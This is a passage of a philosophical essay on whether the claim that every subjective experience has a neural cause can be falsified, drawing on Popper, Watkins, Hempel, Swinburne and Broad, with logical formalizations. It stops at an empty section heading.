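# Falsifiability of universal claims about consciousness

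## What it takes to refute a universal claim

Some claims about consciousness allow no exceptions. In the talk *Our shared condition*, the philosopher John Searle said that processes in the brain cause all of our conscious states, "without exception". A slightly wider version, the *neural-cause claim*, is that every subjective experience has a neural cause. A subjective experience is a state that there is something it is like to be in, such as feeling pain or seeing red. Whether any observation could show the neural-cause claim to be false depends partly on brains, but first on what counts as a refutation. The most influential account of refutation comes from the philosopher of science Karl Popper, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934).

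Changing Searle's "our" to "every" matters because it can change the kind of universal statement being made. Popper separates strictly universal statements, which cover an unlimited number of individuals at any place and time, from numerically universal ones, which cover a finite class in a limited region. "No human being now living on earth is taller than about eight feet" is numerically universal. Given enough time, someone could measure everybody, so the statement amounts to a long list of singular ones. If "our" means the people alive today, Searle's sentence also amounts to such a list, though a very long one. The neural-cause claim covers the experiences of any creature that ever has them, so no such list could be complete.

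### One black swan

No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, because the next one may be black. Popper argues in the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, that singular observations cannot logically justify a universal statement. One observation can refute it, however, since anyone who accepts that a certain bird is a black swan must give up the rule. Popper attributes this asymmetry between verifiability and falsifiability to the logical form of universal statements, which singular statements can contradict but never entail.

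The asymmetry is easier to see when a universal claim is restated as a prohibition. "All swans are white" is equivalent to "there are no non-white swans", and the law of conservation of energy, in Popper's example, can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". Likewise, the neural-cause claim becomes "there is no subjective experience without a neural cause". Its negation, that there is such an experience somewhere, is an *existential statement*, a statement that something of a certain kind exists. Unlike universal claims, existential statements can be verified by one instance but cannot be refuted by a failed search, because nobody can search the whole of space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* illustrates this with unicorns, noting that not seeing one in a particular place does not establish that there is none elsewhere.

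The two sides of a dispute about the neural-cause claim are therefore in unequal positions, because observation could settle it only by turning up an exception. Defenders will not have proved the claim however many neural causes they find, and an opponent who has looked for an exception and found none has not been refuted.

The inference from the black swan to the falsity of the rule is *modus tollens*: if A then B; not B; therefore not A. Here A has to include more than the universal law, because the law on its own yields no observable prediction. "All swans are white" does not entail that there is a white swan, and it is even compatible with "all swans are black" if there are no swans. To get a prediction, we have to add *initial conditions*, which are singular statements about the particular case. In Popper's example, the law is that a thread breaks under any load greater than its tensile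 strength, and the initial conditions are that this thread has a tensile strength of one pound and that somebody hangs a two-pound weight on it. The prediction that this thread will break follows only from the law and the conditions together.

For the swans, let L be the law that all swans are white, r the initial condition "the bird at place k is a swan", and p the prediction "the bird at place k is white". The refutation then runs:

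1. If L and r are both true, then p is true.
2. p is false.
3. Therefore L and r are not both true.

A false prediction shows only that the universal claim L and the initial condition r are not both true. Popper says explicitly that *modus tollens* falsifies the whole system of statements used in the deduction, including the initial conditions, without identifying which statement is false. To conclude that L is false, one must also accept r, in this case that the bird really was a swan.

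When L is the neural-cause claim, the initial condition r is "this person had an experience at a particular time", and the prediction p is "something neural caused that experience". Refuting the claim requires r to be true and p to be false.

### Basic statements and potential falsifiers

Popper calls the statements that can refute a universal claim *basic statements*. A basic statement is a singular statement that an observable event is occurring at a given place and time. The formal requirement is that it have the form "there is a so-and-so in region k", which allows it to contradict a universal law but never to follow from one. The material requirement is that the event be observable, so that other people, suitably placed, can also test the statement. Popper leaves "observable" undefined, but offers as a rough equivalent "an event involving position and movement of macroscopic physical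 bodies". Whether a first-person report of an experience could meet the material requirement is a separate question.

A *potential falsifier* of a theory is a basic statement that would contradict the theory if people accepted it. Popper's example, in his 1982 introduction to *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), is that a black swan stood in front of the statue of Empress Elizabeth in the Volksgarten in Vienna between 10 and 11 in the morning on 16 May 1934. Popper notes that this statement is false, but it is still a potential falsifier of "all swans are white" because it describes something that could have happened, that passers-by could have seen, and that is incompatible with the theory.

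A theory is *falsifiable* if it has at least one potential falsifier. More exactly, according to the chapter *Falsifiability* in the 1959 book, a falsifiable theory divides all possible basic statements, true and false, into those that contradict it and those that do not, with at least one statement in each group. This test is purely logical, so applying it requires no observations.

Whether a universal claim can be refuted depends, though, on which basic statements people are willing to accept. Popper imagines someone who looks at a black swan and says it cannot be a swan, because swans are essentially white. As that person uses the word "swan", nothing could falsify "all swans are white". A defender of the neural-cause claim could likewise refuse to call anything without a neural cause an "experience". The claim would then be safe from refutation, but it would no longer be about the world.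 Popper therefore requires anyone who puts forward a claim as empirical to specify the conditions under which they would consider it falsified.

### From falsifiable to falsified

A theory is falsifiable if it has potential falsifiers, even if nobody has accepted any of them. Many possible measurements would contradict Einstein's principle that inertial and gravitational mass are proportional, but the physicists Eötvös and Dicke looked for one and only corroborated the principle. It is falsifiable but has not been falsified, while Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom is both falsifiable and false. Popper thought much of the criticism of falsifiability confused being falsifiable with having been falsified. Critics point out that no experiment conclusively disproves a theory, because there are always ways to rescue it from an awkward result, but Popper had maintained this from the start.

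Falsifying a claim involves a decision, because every basic statement is open to further tests and investigators have to stop somewhere and accept one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Karl Popper* recounts Popper's comparison of this decision to trial by jury. The jurors follow rules, weigh the evidence and agree on a statement of fact. Their agreement does not make the statement true, and a court may later quash the verdict.

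Popper adds a further demand, which is hard to meet when the claim is about consciousness. Falsifying a theory requires accepting a basic statement that contradicts it, but this is not enough, because a few stray observations that contradict the theory "will hardly induce us to reject it as falsified", as *Falsifiability* puts it. Someone must also propose a low-level hypothesis that describes a reproducible effect, and this *falsifying hypothesis*, as Popper calls it, must itself pass tests. Against "all ravens are black", it could be as modest as the statement that there is a family of white ravens in the New York zoo. A single sighting of a white raven would be enough to contradict the claim logically, but Popper's method requires something that other people can check.

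The extra demand is needed because laboratories regularly produce effects that later vanish. Michelson's experiment, a test for the earth's motion through the ether, had come out negative, including when the physicist Dayton Miller ran it. Between 1921 and 1926, Miller repeated it at Mount Wilson and got a positive result. Later tests were negative again, and physicists attributed the discrepancy to unknown sources of error. Popper calls a result an "occult effect" if its discoverer can give no instructions for reproducing it, and says that no serious physicist would publish one as a discovery. On this view, science cannot decide whether events that are unrepeatable in principle ever happen.

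"Reproducible" is a weaker requirement here than it sounds. When the biologist and philosopher J. H. Woodger asked how many times an effect must actually be reproduced, Popper answered that in some cases it need not be reproduced even once. For example, a visitor who arrives at the zoo and learns that the white ravens have died can still question witnesses and examine documents to form an opinion about whether they existed.

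Suppose a patient describes a vivid experience from a period in which the monitors registered no brain activity. At best this gives us a stray basic statement. A falsifying hypothesis would be more like the claim that people who undergo a certain procedure have experiences of a certain kind that nothing in their nervous systems causes. Other investigators could try the procedure and might fail to get the result, so the hypothesis could itself be tested. This demand for repeatability is harder to meet with experiences than with ravens. A second investigator can usually examine the same raven, but an experience is over by then, leaving only recordings and somebody's memory. Popper's reply to Woodger suggests that a single well-documented case would still deserve consideration. Even so, it would be odd to give up such a broad claim because of one case that nobody could reproduce.

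### What falsifiability is a test of

Popper proposed falsifiability as a *criterion of demarcation*, a way of telling the statements of empirical science from those of logic, mathematics and metaphysics. It separates two kinds of meaningful statement and, as Popper puts it, draws a line "inside meaningful language, not around it". It is easy to mistake for a criterion of meaning because the logical positivists, whom Popper was arguing with, wanted one. They proposed that a statement has meaning only if there is some possible way to verify it. Popper objected that this would throw out the laws of nature along with metaphysics, since nobody can verify a strictly universal statement.

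An unfalsifiable statement can still be true or useful. "There are white ravens" is unfalsifiable, like every bare existential statement, but it may very well be true. Popper credits speculative atomism, a metaphysical idea, with having helped science advance.

The closest relative of the neural-cause claim in Popper's book is the principle that every event has a cause, which Popper classes as metaphysical. Combined with "a catastrophe is occurring here", the principle implies "this catastrophe has a cause", but no basic statement that anyone could check follows from this. Popper neither adopts nor rejects the principle, and puts in its place a methodological rule that we should never give up trying to explain events causally. A neuroscientist could likewise treat the neural-cause claim as a standing instruction to keep looking for the neural cause. That use seems respectable to me, but anyone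 who adopts it cannot also cite tests the claim has survived, because an instruction is not tested.

### The two halves of a counterexample

Like the causal principle, the neural-cause claim is unfalsifiable if no one could ever accept a counterexample to it. To accept one, someone would have to establish that an experience occurred and that nothing neural caused it.

The evidence for the first is normally a *report*, meaning any verbal or behavioural sign a person gives of what they are experiencing, such as a spoken description or the press of a button. The evidence for the second comes from observing the brain, where researchers mostly find *neural correlates*, meaning brain activity that regularly accompanies an experience, whether or not it causes the experience. If somebody is in pain without the usual correlate, some other brain activity may still be causing the pain.

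Anyone walking past the black swan in the Volksgarten could have seen both that it was a swan and that it was black. An experience without a neural cause would be harder to identify, because only the person having an experience can observe it directly and nobody can observe the absence of a cause. Popper lists "all human actions are egotistic" among the unfalsifiable theories because any generous act may have a selfish motive that nobody has noticed. An experience may likewise have an unnoticed neural cause. The neural-cause claim is what the philosopher J. W. N. Watkins called an all-and-some statement (for *every* experience there is *some* neural cause), and the "some" allows for causes that no one has yet thought to look for.

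## Why a missing cause is not a black swan

Finding one black swan refutes "all swans are white", but refuting the claim that every experience has a neural cause takes more than finding one experience. Somebody would also have to show that no neural event caused it, because the claim allows any neural event to be the cause.

Let Ex stand for "x is a subjective experience", Ny for "y is a neural event" and Cyx for "y causes x". What "neural" and "causes" should cover is a large question, but it does not affect the form of the claim. With ∀ for "every", ∃ for "some", → for "if … then", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", the neural-cause claim is:

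∀x(Ex → ∃y(Ny ∧ Cyx))

In words: for every x, if x is an experience, then there is some y that is a neural event and causes x. We reach its denial in three steps:

1. ¬∀x(Ex → ∃y(Ny ∧ Cyx)): not every experience has a neural cause.
2. ∃x(Ex ∧ ¬∃y(Ny ∧ Cyx)): there is an experience for which no neural event is a cause.
3. ∃x(Ex ∧ ∀y(Ny → ¬Cyx)): there is an experience that every neural event fails to cause.

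The denial of "all swans are white" is ∃x(Sx ∧ ¬Wx), "there is a swan that is not white", and a single non-white swan proves it. The neural-cause claim is that every conscious state has some neural cause. Its denial is that at least one conscious state has none, so any counterexample includes the universal statement that every neural event fails to cause that state.

### Why no list is long enough

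Suppose investigators could establish that none of the neural events their instruments can detect, b₁ to bₙ, caused a particular experience, a. Their findings would not entail that a had no neural cause, because an event nobody measured, bₙ₊₁, may have caused it. This holds for any finite n, so examining more events does not help.

The investigators can infer the denial from their findings only if they also assume that b₁ to bₙ are all the neural events there are. This assumption is a universal statement, and their observations of those events don't entail it.

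A human brain has a finite number of neurons, so a statement about all the neural events in one skull during one minute is only numerically universal in Popper's sense. In principle somebody could check it event by event, although no instrument records every neuron in a human brain at once. Mongin (1986), in *Are "All-and-Some" Statements Falsifiable After All?*, points out that the usual argument for calling all-and-some statements unfalsifiable assumes an infinite universe of discourse. But the neural-cause claim is not limited to one skull or one minute. Investigators who limit their search in this way assume that the cause of an experience lies in the nervous system of whoever has it, and shortly before it. That assumption is plausible, but it is not part of the claim, so a refutation that relies on it counts only against the claim and the assumption together.

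### Mothers, soul-mates and solvents

The argument that Mongin was discussing comes from Watkins, who taught at the London School of Economics and called himself a convinced Popperian. Watkins, in *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), took issue with the logical empiricists, who held that every true-or-false statement is either analytic or empirical. An analytic statement is one whose denial contradicts itself, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and an empirical statement is one that makes some observable difference. Watkins thought that all-and-some statements were neither. He compared them with three other kinds of statement:

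| Kind of statement | Example | Can observation verify it? | Can observation falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumscribed existential | There is a mermaid in this lake | Yes | Yes |
| Universal hypothesis | All ravens are black | No | Yes |
| Purely existential | There is a mermaid somewhere | Yes | No |
| All-and-some | Every substance has a solvent | No | No |

A "circumscribed" statement specifies a region that somebody could search. If there is a mermaid in the lake, the probability that we will see her is 1 if we search all of it and 0.1 if we search only a random tenth. The larger the region, the less likely we are to see her, and once Watkins removes the boundary, the probability falls to zero. We can't verify the "all" in an all-and-some statement or falsify the "some".

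But some statements with this grammar are testable. Watkins contrasts "everybody has a mother" with "everybody has a soul-mate". The claim about mothers means that an umbilical cord once joined each of us to somebody, so an investigator knows where to look. Someone could trace a person's life back to its beginning and find that it started in a test-tube, with no cord. "Everybody has a soul-mate somewhere" doesn't specify where to look, so a lifetime of looking in vain does not count against it. On this view, an all-and-some statement is empirical if it leads to existential statements about regions that somebody could search and find empty.

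The neural-cause claim seems to fall between the two. Most of its defenders would tell us to look inside the head, which is much more specific than "somewhere". But there is no known connection that an investigator could follow from an experience back to its cause.

The solvent example comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation* (1945), he required only that an empirical statement be testable in principle, and counted "every substance is soluble in some solvent" as empirical. Watkins replied that if a substance dissolves, we know it is soluble, but if it has not dissolved so far, somebody may find a solvent for it tomorrow. Hempel then suggested in a letter that we could split "this substance is insoluble" into smaller hypotheses, such as "it is insoluble in b" and "it is insoluble in c", and test them one at a time. According to Watkins, the same difficulty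 returns for these smaller hypotheses. A lump of sugar may fail to dissolve in one glass of water, but it would be wrong to infer that sugar is insoluble in water.

This makes the investigators' problem worse, because the entry "b₇ did not cause a" in their list of neural events is not an observation either. They can observe that b₇ took place, and perhaps accept a report that a did. If they suppress activity of the same kind in a second trial and the person has the same experience again, this shows that the experience can occur without such activity. But b₇ may still have caused it the first time, and something else may have caused it the second time.

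A search can also miss a cause when candidates are tested only one at a time. Neither nitric acid nor hydrochloric acid dissolves gold, but a mixture of the two, aqua regia, does. A chemist who tested each acid separately would have wrongly concluded that gold could not be dissolved with them. Investigators who examine neural events singly could likewise rule out each one and miss a cause that consists of several acting together.

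### Factual but untestable

Watkins argues that all-and-some statements are not empty, even though they are compatible with every observation, because they conflict with some scientific hypotheses. "Every substance has a solvent" is compatible with "nobody has ever seen gold dissolve" but not with "gold is insoluble", a factual hypothesis that a single dissolving nugget would refute. Likewise, the neural-cause claim is compatible with "nobody has traced this patient's visions to a neural event" but not with "visions of this kind have no neural cause". An analytic statement is compatible with every factual statement, so the neural-cause claim is not analytic.

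Watkins argues similarly against calling such statements meaningless. "Activity in certain nerve fibres causes every pain" is a meaningful hypothesis, and it entails that every pain has some neural cause. It would be strange if a meaningful statement entailed a meaningless one. Watkins also denies that an all-and-some statement is a disguised instruction, because factual hypotheses entail it and facts do not entail instructions. He grants that reading it as an instruction is psychologically apt, since a researcher's determinism is often more like a resolve to look for causes than a belief that they exist. But a neuroscientist who uses the neural-cause claim as an instruction to keep looking may still ask whether it is true, and Watkins thinks an omniscient mind would know the answer.

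He calls the more influential doctrines of this kind *haunted-universe doctrines*. A quiet night in a supposedly haunted house does not refute the story, because ghosts are often invisible, but a watcher who hears rustling and thinks he sees a shape move has in some sense confirmed it. Determinism works the same way. Every law scientists discover seems to reveal part of the hidden order, and every event that seems lawless can be attributed to our ignorance.

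Watkins thinks favourable instances count for very little in support of a universal claim. To find out whether all swans are white, it is more useful to ask the keeper of a swannery whether he has ever seen a swan that was not white than how many white ones he has seen. Favourable instances are also weak evidence because "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything is either black or not a raven", which makes a white shoe a favourable instance. By the same reasoning, every teapot is a favourable instance of the neural-cause claim, since it is not an experience. Watkins concludes that only unsuccessful attempts to find a counter-instance confirm a universal hypothesis. By this standard, the many neural correlates of experience that researchers have found do not in themselves confirm the neural-cause claim. Many of those studies did test something that could have failed, but it was a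 narrower claim about a particular part of the brain.

A year later, in *Confirmable and Influential Metaphysics*, Watkins (1958) included a doctrine of psycho-physical correspondence among his examples. According to this doctrine, every mental event an organism experiences has a corresponding physical event in the organism, and whenever the mental event recurs, so does the physical one. Banno (2020), a contributor to an online philosophy forum, quotes the passage in *Confirmable and influential Metaphysics*.

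The correspondence doctrine is close to the neural-cause claim, but the corresponding physical event in the organism need not be neural or a cause. On the other hand, the doctrine requires the same physical event each time, while the neural-cause claim allows a headache to have different neural causes on different days. Investigators can therefore test a candidate event once they have named one, since a headache that returns without that event rules it out. But the doctrine names no candidate, so its defenders can look for a better one. Watkins classed the doctrine as untestable even though it confines the search to the organism. Limiting where to search apparently does not help much if nobody has specified what to look for.

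Watkins was extending an idea of Popper's. D'Agostino and Jarvie say that his papers of this period tried to rehabilitate metaphysics within Popper's philosophy and drew out an implication that Popper had not yet stressed. Popper had set the causal principle aside as metaphysical because it yields nothing more checkable than "this catastrophe has a cause", and "this headache has a neural cause" is no easier to check.

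Popper also noticed an ambiguity in the principle that every event *can* be causally explained. If "can" means only that an explanation is logically possible, the principle is a tautology, because we can make up a law and initial conditions from which any event follows. If it means that every event is in fact an instance of a law, the principle is factual but unfalsifiable. "Every experience can be explained neurally" is ambiguous in the same way, and someone who asserts it as a fact about the world may be tempted to defend it as a tautology.

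### Hempel's reply

Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, rejected the conclusion that there is an important class of factual but non-empirical statements. He accepted that most statements combining "all" and "some" are not strictly falsifiable, but added in a footnote that some are falsifiable "in the wider sense", when joined to a universal hypothesis. His example has the form ∀x∃y(Px ∨ Qy), which means that for every x there is some y such that x is P or y is Q. Together with the hypothesis ∀y¬Qy, that nothing is Q, this implies that everything is P. A single thing that is not P would therefore contradict the two statements together.

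The solvent doctrine works in the same way. "Every substance has a solvent" and "gold is insoluble" together entail that there is no gold, so any gold ring refutes the pair. For the neural-cause claim, let C be some condition of the brain:

1. Every subjective experience has a neural cause.
2. No neural activity capable of causing experience occurs in condition C.
3. Whatever causes an experience in C also occurs in C.
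4. Therefore no experience occurs in C.

Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but without it, activity from before C began might cause an experience during C. Together, the three premises rule out any experience during C, so if someone has one, at least one of the premises is false.

The footnote does not dispute Watkins's claim that an all-and-some statement, taken alone, is compatible with every finite set of observations. Nor does entailing an observation when joined to other statements show that a statement is testable, unless we restrict what we may add. Watkins recalls that A. J. Ayer, a leading logical empiricist, had this problem with an early definition of "empirical". The sentences "the Absolute is lazy" and "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "this is white", which neither entails alone, so by that definition the laziness of the Absolute would be an empirical matter.

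The natural restriction is that the added hypothesis must be testable independently of the claim it helps to test. "Gold is insoluble" meets this condition, because a chemist can try to dissolve gold without taking a view on whether every substance has a solvent. Watkins himself asks whether a high-level hypothesis yields new empirical hypotheses when combined with other empirical ones. The solvent doctrine seems to meet that standard, so Hempel has a better case here than Watkins allowed.

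In *A Rejoinder To Professor Hempel's Reply* (1958), Watkins protests that he had never called every all-and-some statement unfalsifiable. Hempel had cited one that scientists really use, the hypothesis that every elementary particle has an anti-particle. Watkins answers that this hypothesis was testable because, together with a description of an experimental set-up, it had led physicists to expect certain phenomena in the cyclotron at Berkeley about once an hour. The cyclotron and the hourly rate came from knowledge of the apparatus rather than from the hypothesis, so in this case too an all-and-some statement became testable because scientists had added something to it. The addition let physicists work out where the anti-particle should appear if it existed, and nobody can yet do the same for the cause of an arbitrary experience.

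Watkins and Hempel also disagreed about whether evidence could count against an all-and-some statement. Watkins had said that on Hempel's own theory of confirmation nothing could disconfirm "every substance has a solvent". Hempel called this mistaken, since in his theory whatever confirms a statement's negation disconfirms the statement. An observation report confirms a hypothesis, on this theory, if it implies that the hypothesis would be true in a world containing only the objects in the report. Suppose a report describes an experience a, which is not itself a neural event, and two neural events b₁ and b₂, neither of which caused it. In a world that contained nothing else, a would be an experience without a neural cause, so the report confirms the denial of the neural-cause claim and thereby disconfirms the claim.

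Hempel seems to be right about his theory, at least if we allow "b₁ did not cause a" as an observation. But anybody can find two neural events that did not cause a given headache, so disconfirmation in this sense is easy to get and falls far short of refutation. The *Rejoinder* attacks the assumption that "b₁ did not cause a" can be an observation. Watkins says that one observation of a substance dissolving entails that it is soluble, while no number of failures to dissolve entails that it is insoluble. If "did not cause" behaves like "insoluble", no observation report can contain it.

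Adding a premise about condition C therefore only shifts the burden of proof. Premise 2 amounts to saying that no neural event in C causes an experience, which is the same universal statement that the investigators could not get from their list. If somebody has an experience in C, a defender of the neural-cause claim will say that C was not as quiet as we thought.

The strength of this reply depends on the grounds for premise 2. If investigators believe it only because nobody has ever reported an experience in C, the first such report removes their reason, and the neural-cause claim is untouched. If they have instead measured the brain in C and found no activity of any kind, their reason does not depend on reports, and a defender of the claim would have to find fault with the measurements. Physiologists could investigate that dispute, as well as whether the brain is inactive enough in any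 actual condition.

### Evidence short of refutation

Popper's account of falsification already requires scientists to accept a general hypothesis on the basis of tests. If "gold is insoluble" had survived enough tests, it would closely resemble a falsifying hypothesis for the doctrine that every substance has a solvent. It would not meet Popper's definition, which also requires accepted basic statements that contradict the theory, because no basic statement contradicts this doctrine. Still, someone who accepts on good evidence that gold is insoluble can hardly go on believing that every substance has a solvent. Evidence can apparently give us good reason to reject a statement that it cannot strictly falsify.

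Richard Swinburne examined this possibility for determinism. His *Physical Determinism* (1969) replaces "every event has a cause" with a more exact all-and-some statement: for every physical state there is, at some earlier instant, a set of conditions jointly sufficient for its occurrence. G. J. Warnock had called the causal principle vacuous because no event could ever occur that it would be necessary, or even natural, to describe as uncaused. Watkins objected that a statement can be compatible with every observation and still not be vacuous. Swinburne objects instead that Warnock was wrong about the evidence, and he sets out to analyse in detail what would count for and against the claim.

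Quantum theory is the obvious candidate for evidence against determinism. People doubt determinism because this very well tested theory gives only probabilities for events such as the decay of an atom at a given moment. Nobody examined a decaying atom and ruled out everything that might have made it decay when it did.

Even this is not conclusive. Some had taken a theorem of John von Neumann's to prove that no deeper theory could keep the predictions of quantum theory and also predict every physical state perfectly. Swinburne says von Neumann proved at most that adding laws about hidden properties to the basic laws of quantum theory cannot give perfect predictions. A deeper theory could drop some of those basic laws, and David Bohm showed in 1952 that this was possible. Swinburne adds that some such theory can always be constructed, if only trivially.

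The case against the claim that every experience has a neural cause might have to resemble the case against determinism. A single blank brain recording during a vivid experience would be weak evidence, like a single atomic decay that nobody could explain. A theory that repeatedly and correctly predicted when experiences occur without neural causes would be much stronger evidence. A defender of the claim could still postulate an undetected neural process, as a determinist can always postulate hidden conditions, but we would eventually expect the defender to say what that process was.

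### Turning the claim into one that can fail

Watkins says we can always turn an all-and-some statement into an ordinary universal hypothesis by specifying the relation between its two variables until it becomes testable. He does this for the claim about mothers by bringing in the umbilical cord. Doing the same for the neural-cause claim takes several decisions, and the figures below are only illustrative.

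- **The experience.** Instead of all experiences, take a healthy adult's experience of seeing a brief flash on a screen.
- **The brain region.** Instead of any neural event anywhere, take activity in the visual cortex, at the back of the brain.
- **The time window.** Count only activity between 50 and 500 milliseconds after the flash.
- **The instrument.** Use magnetoencephalography, a technique for measuring the magnetic fields of active neurons from outside the head, and count only signals at least twice as strong as those before the flash.
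- **The relation.** Replace "causes", which no scanner records, with "occurs in the window".

The resulting claim is "Whenever a healthy adult sees such a flash, the scanner records activity in the visual cortex, within the window, that is at least twice as strong as before." Its form is ∀x(Fx → Rx), where Fx means that x is an experience of this kind and Rx means that the scanner records such a signal. The "some" is gone, as it is when Watkins rewrites "everybody has a mother" as "everybody is mothered".

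This claim has potential falsifiers. One is the statement that a woman in the laboratory saw the flash at 10:15 on a certain Tuesday while the scanner recorded nothing above the threshold. If we accept her report, it is a counterexample to the claim. If other laboratories can reproduce the result with other people, they also have a falsifying hypothesis.

Suppose someone sees a flash without the predicted brain activity. That refutes the laboratory's theory about where and when the activity behind seeing a flash takes place, and the activity may no longer be a useful test for whether someone saw one. But it doesn't refute the claim that every such experience has a neural cause. Even if the narrow claim is worded causally, as "activity of this kind causes every such experience", it entails the neural-cause claim but isn't entailed by it, so the neural-cause claim can be true when the narrow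 one is false. The cause may lie in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, or it may act before the measured time window, or produce a signal too weak for the scanner.

Confirming the narrow claim would also prove less than one might hope. A signal that turned up every time would be a neural correlate of seeing flashes. It might be only a by-product of the cause, and we would learn nothing from it about pain or dreams.

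The laboratory can try again with the whole cortex, a longer window and a better scanner, and if that fails it can try the entire nervous system. Each version can fail, but no finite number of failures refutes the general claim. At some point, though, people may reasonably give up. Watkins describes someone who searches for the cure for a disease and is repeatedly disappointed. If he stops, he has in effect refuted an empirical hypothesis, that a cure exists which somebody could discover in, say, three years of hard research. But if he keeps searching whatever happens, the existence of a cure has become an article of faith for him. Watkins remarks that such pig-headedness is sometimes more fruitful for science than sober acquiescence.

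Popper faced a similar problem with probability. The hypothesis that a coin lands heads half the time does not exclude any finite run of tosses, because even a thousand heads in a row is only very improbable. The hypothesis is therefore logically unfalsifiable, yet physicists regularly reject probability hypotheses. Popper's explanation is that they have decided, as a matter of method, to treat highly improbable events as if the hypothesis prohibited them. Neuroscientists could make a comparable decision. They could agree in advance on a list of brain regions, time windows and instruments, and conclude that there is no neural cause if they find none after checking the whole list. They would not be logically required to agree to this, but anyone who rejected every version of such an agreement could hardly keep presenting the neural-cause claim as empirical.

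### What an untestable claim can do

As Watkins puts it, a principle that forbade nothing would regulate nothing. All-and-some doctrines do exclude hypotheses, even though they exclude no observations. His historical examples are the mechanistic world-view of Descartes, Boyle and Newton, and the field world-view of Faraday.

Suppose two neuroscientists get a blank recording from a patient who later describes a vivid experience. The one who accepts the claim that every experience has a neural cause will ask whether the electrodes were in the right place, or whether the experience took place later, when the brain was active again, rather than propose that it had no neural cause. Her colleague, who agrees about the recording but does not accept the claim, may hypothesize that experiences of this kind have no neural cause and look for more cases. Her questions lead fairly directly to new measurements,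 which is a good practical reason to start with them.

Irrefutability is still no advantage in a doctrine. Popper calls it a vice in *The Metaphysical Problem*, a part of *Realism and the Aim of Science*, and admits that his own belief in a real external world has this flaw. He thinks we can still argue about irrefutable doctrines and have better reasons for some than for others. For example, he defends realism at length but says he does not believe in universal causation, only in the much weaker principle that there is at least one true law of nature. A defender of the neural-cause claim could argue for it in a similar way, by pointing to how much the search for neural causes has explained so far and how little its rivals have.

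The same prohibition has a drawback, however. If some experiences really do lack a neural cause, researchers who never consider that hypothesis will keep searching the brain for one.

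## What "has a neural cause" can mean

Suppose someone is in pain while the brain activity that usually accompanies pain is missing. Whether this counts against the neural-cause claim depends on what "has a neural cause" means. The phrase can refer to at least five relations, and an observation that contradicts one may be compatible with the others. In 1949, the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad formulated a principle that combines several of them.

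### Broad's principle, clause by clause

*The Relevance of Psychical Research to Philosophy* (Broad, 1949) lists nine "basic limiting principles" that educated people and scientists of the time took for granted. Broad called one of them the dependence of mind on brain.

Its first clause makes an event in the brain of a living body a necessary, "even if not a sufficient", immediate condition of any mental event. An experience that occurred while nothing was happening in the person's brain would contradict this. The same kind of brain event could still occur without any experience, because the condition need not be sufficient. "Immediate" means that nothing comes between the two, so a brain event that started a non-neural process, which then led to the experience a minute later, would not meet the condition. The clause is also stricter than the neural-cause claim because it requires an event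 in the brain, whereas a neural cause could be in the spinal cord.

Broad then gives each mental event a brain event of its own. This rules out a case in which hearing a sound and smelling an odor both depend on the same burst of activity. It is hard to see how anyone could observe such a case, because the boundaries between brain events depend on how we divide up the activity.

Broad's next two clauses are about similarity. Under the first, dissimilar mental events depend on dissimilar brain events, so a person who felt pain at noon and pleasure at one o'clock, with exactly the same brain activity both times, would be a counterexample. Under the second, similar mental events depend on similar brain events, which rules out two indistinguishable headaches with quite different brain activity. The neural-cause claim allows such headaches, so finding a pair would refute the second clause but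 not the claim.

Under the remaining clauses, each person's experiences depend on events in one brain, and different persons' experiences "in general" depend on different brains. Broad allows exceptions to the second rule. Some experiences in sleep or delirium are so loosely connected that they hardly belong to anyone, and psychiatrists describe cases of multiple personality in which several persons' experiences seem to depend on one brain. He allows no exception to the first rule for a person whose experiences depend on two brains.

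The dependence principle does not contain the word "cause". It requires less than Broad's neighbouring principle about perception, under which a brain event is the immediate cause of every sensation and wholly determines its character.

### Five readings

Broad's principle contains a correlation, a necessary condition and part of what philosophers now call supervenience. The table adds two relations that the principle leaves out: causation in the interventionist sense, and identity.

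| Reading | What it means | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Experiences of a given kind always come with neural activity of a matching kind | An experience of that kind without the matching activity |
| Necessary condition | No experience could occur without some neural event | An experience while no neural event occurs |
| Interventionist cause | For every experience there is neural activity such that changing it would change the experience | An experience that stays the same whatever anyone does to the nervous system |
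| Supervenience | There is no difference in experience without a difference in the brain | Different experiences with exactly the same brain state |
| Identity | Every experience is a neural event | An experience that differs from every neural event in some respect, such as when it begins |

A correlation can hold without exception and still be accidental. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, republished with a postscript in 1967), Herbert Feigl imagines a world in which platinum is always solid, but only because the temperature never rises high enough to melt it. Similarly, every experience so far might have come with brain activity even if an experience without it was possible. Feigl concludes that we have no test for causal necessity beyond our tests for regularity. But an experimenter with a furnace can heat platinum to temperatures that would never have occurred otherwise and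 see whether it stays solid. The interventionist reading relies on tests of this kind.

In *Pushing Brains*, Martin Kurthen describes supervenience as the claim that mental properties cannot change without an underlying change in cerebral properties, though cerebral properties can change without a mental change. Broad's clause about dissimilar mental events covers only part of this, because it compares one experience with another. It allows the same brain state to come with pain on Monday and no experience at all on Tuesday, which supervenience rules out.

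A violation of supervenience would be very hard to detect, because nobody can establish that two brain states are exactly alike. Even repeating an experience doesn't produce such a pair. Popper's *A Critical Note on Parallelism*, part of his 1977 book with the neurophysiologist John Eccles, describes looking at a red flower, closing the eyes for a second and looking again. The second experience differs from the first because it includes recognising the flower, and Popper sees no reason to think the two brain states were very similar either.

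In *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), David Lewis defines the identity theory as the hypothesis that every experience is, as a matter of fact, some physical state, specifically a neurochemical one. Taken literally, this means that the brain event that is a pain does not cause the pain, because nothing causes itself. J. J. C. Smart makes a similar point about correlation in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), noting that we can correlate a burglar with his footprints but not with himself. For an identity theorist, a pain has a neural cause only if an *earlier* neural event caused the brain event that is the pain. This is no doubt what usually happens, but an electrode that set off the right brain event directly would be a non-neural cause of pain.

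### What stimulation adds to correlation

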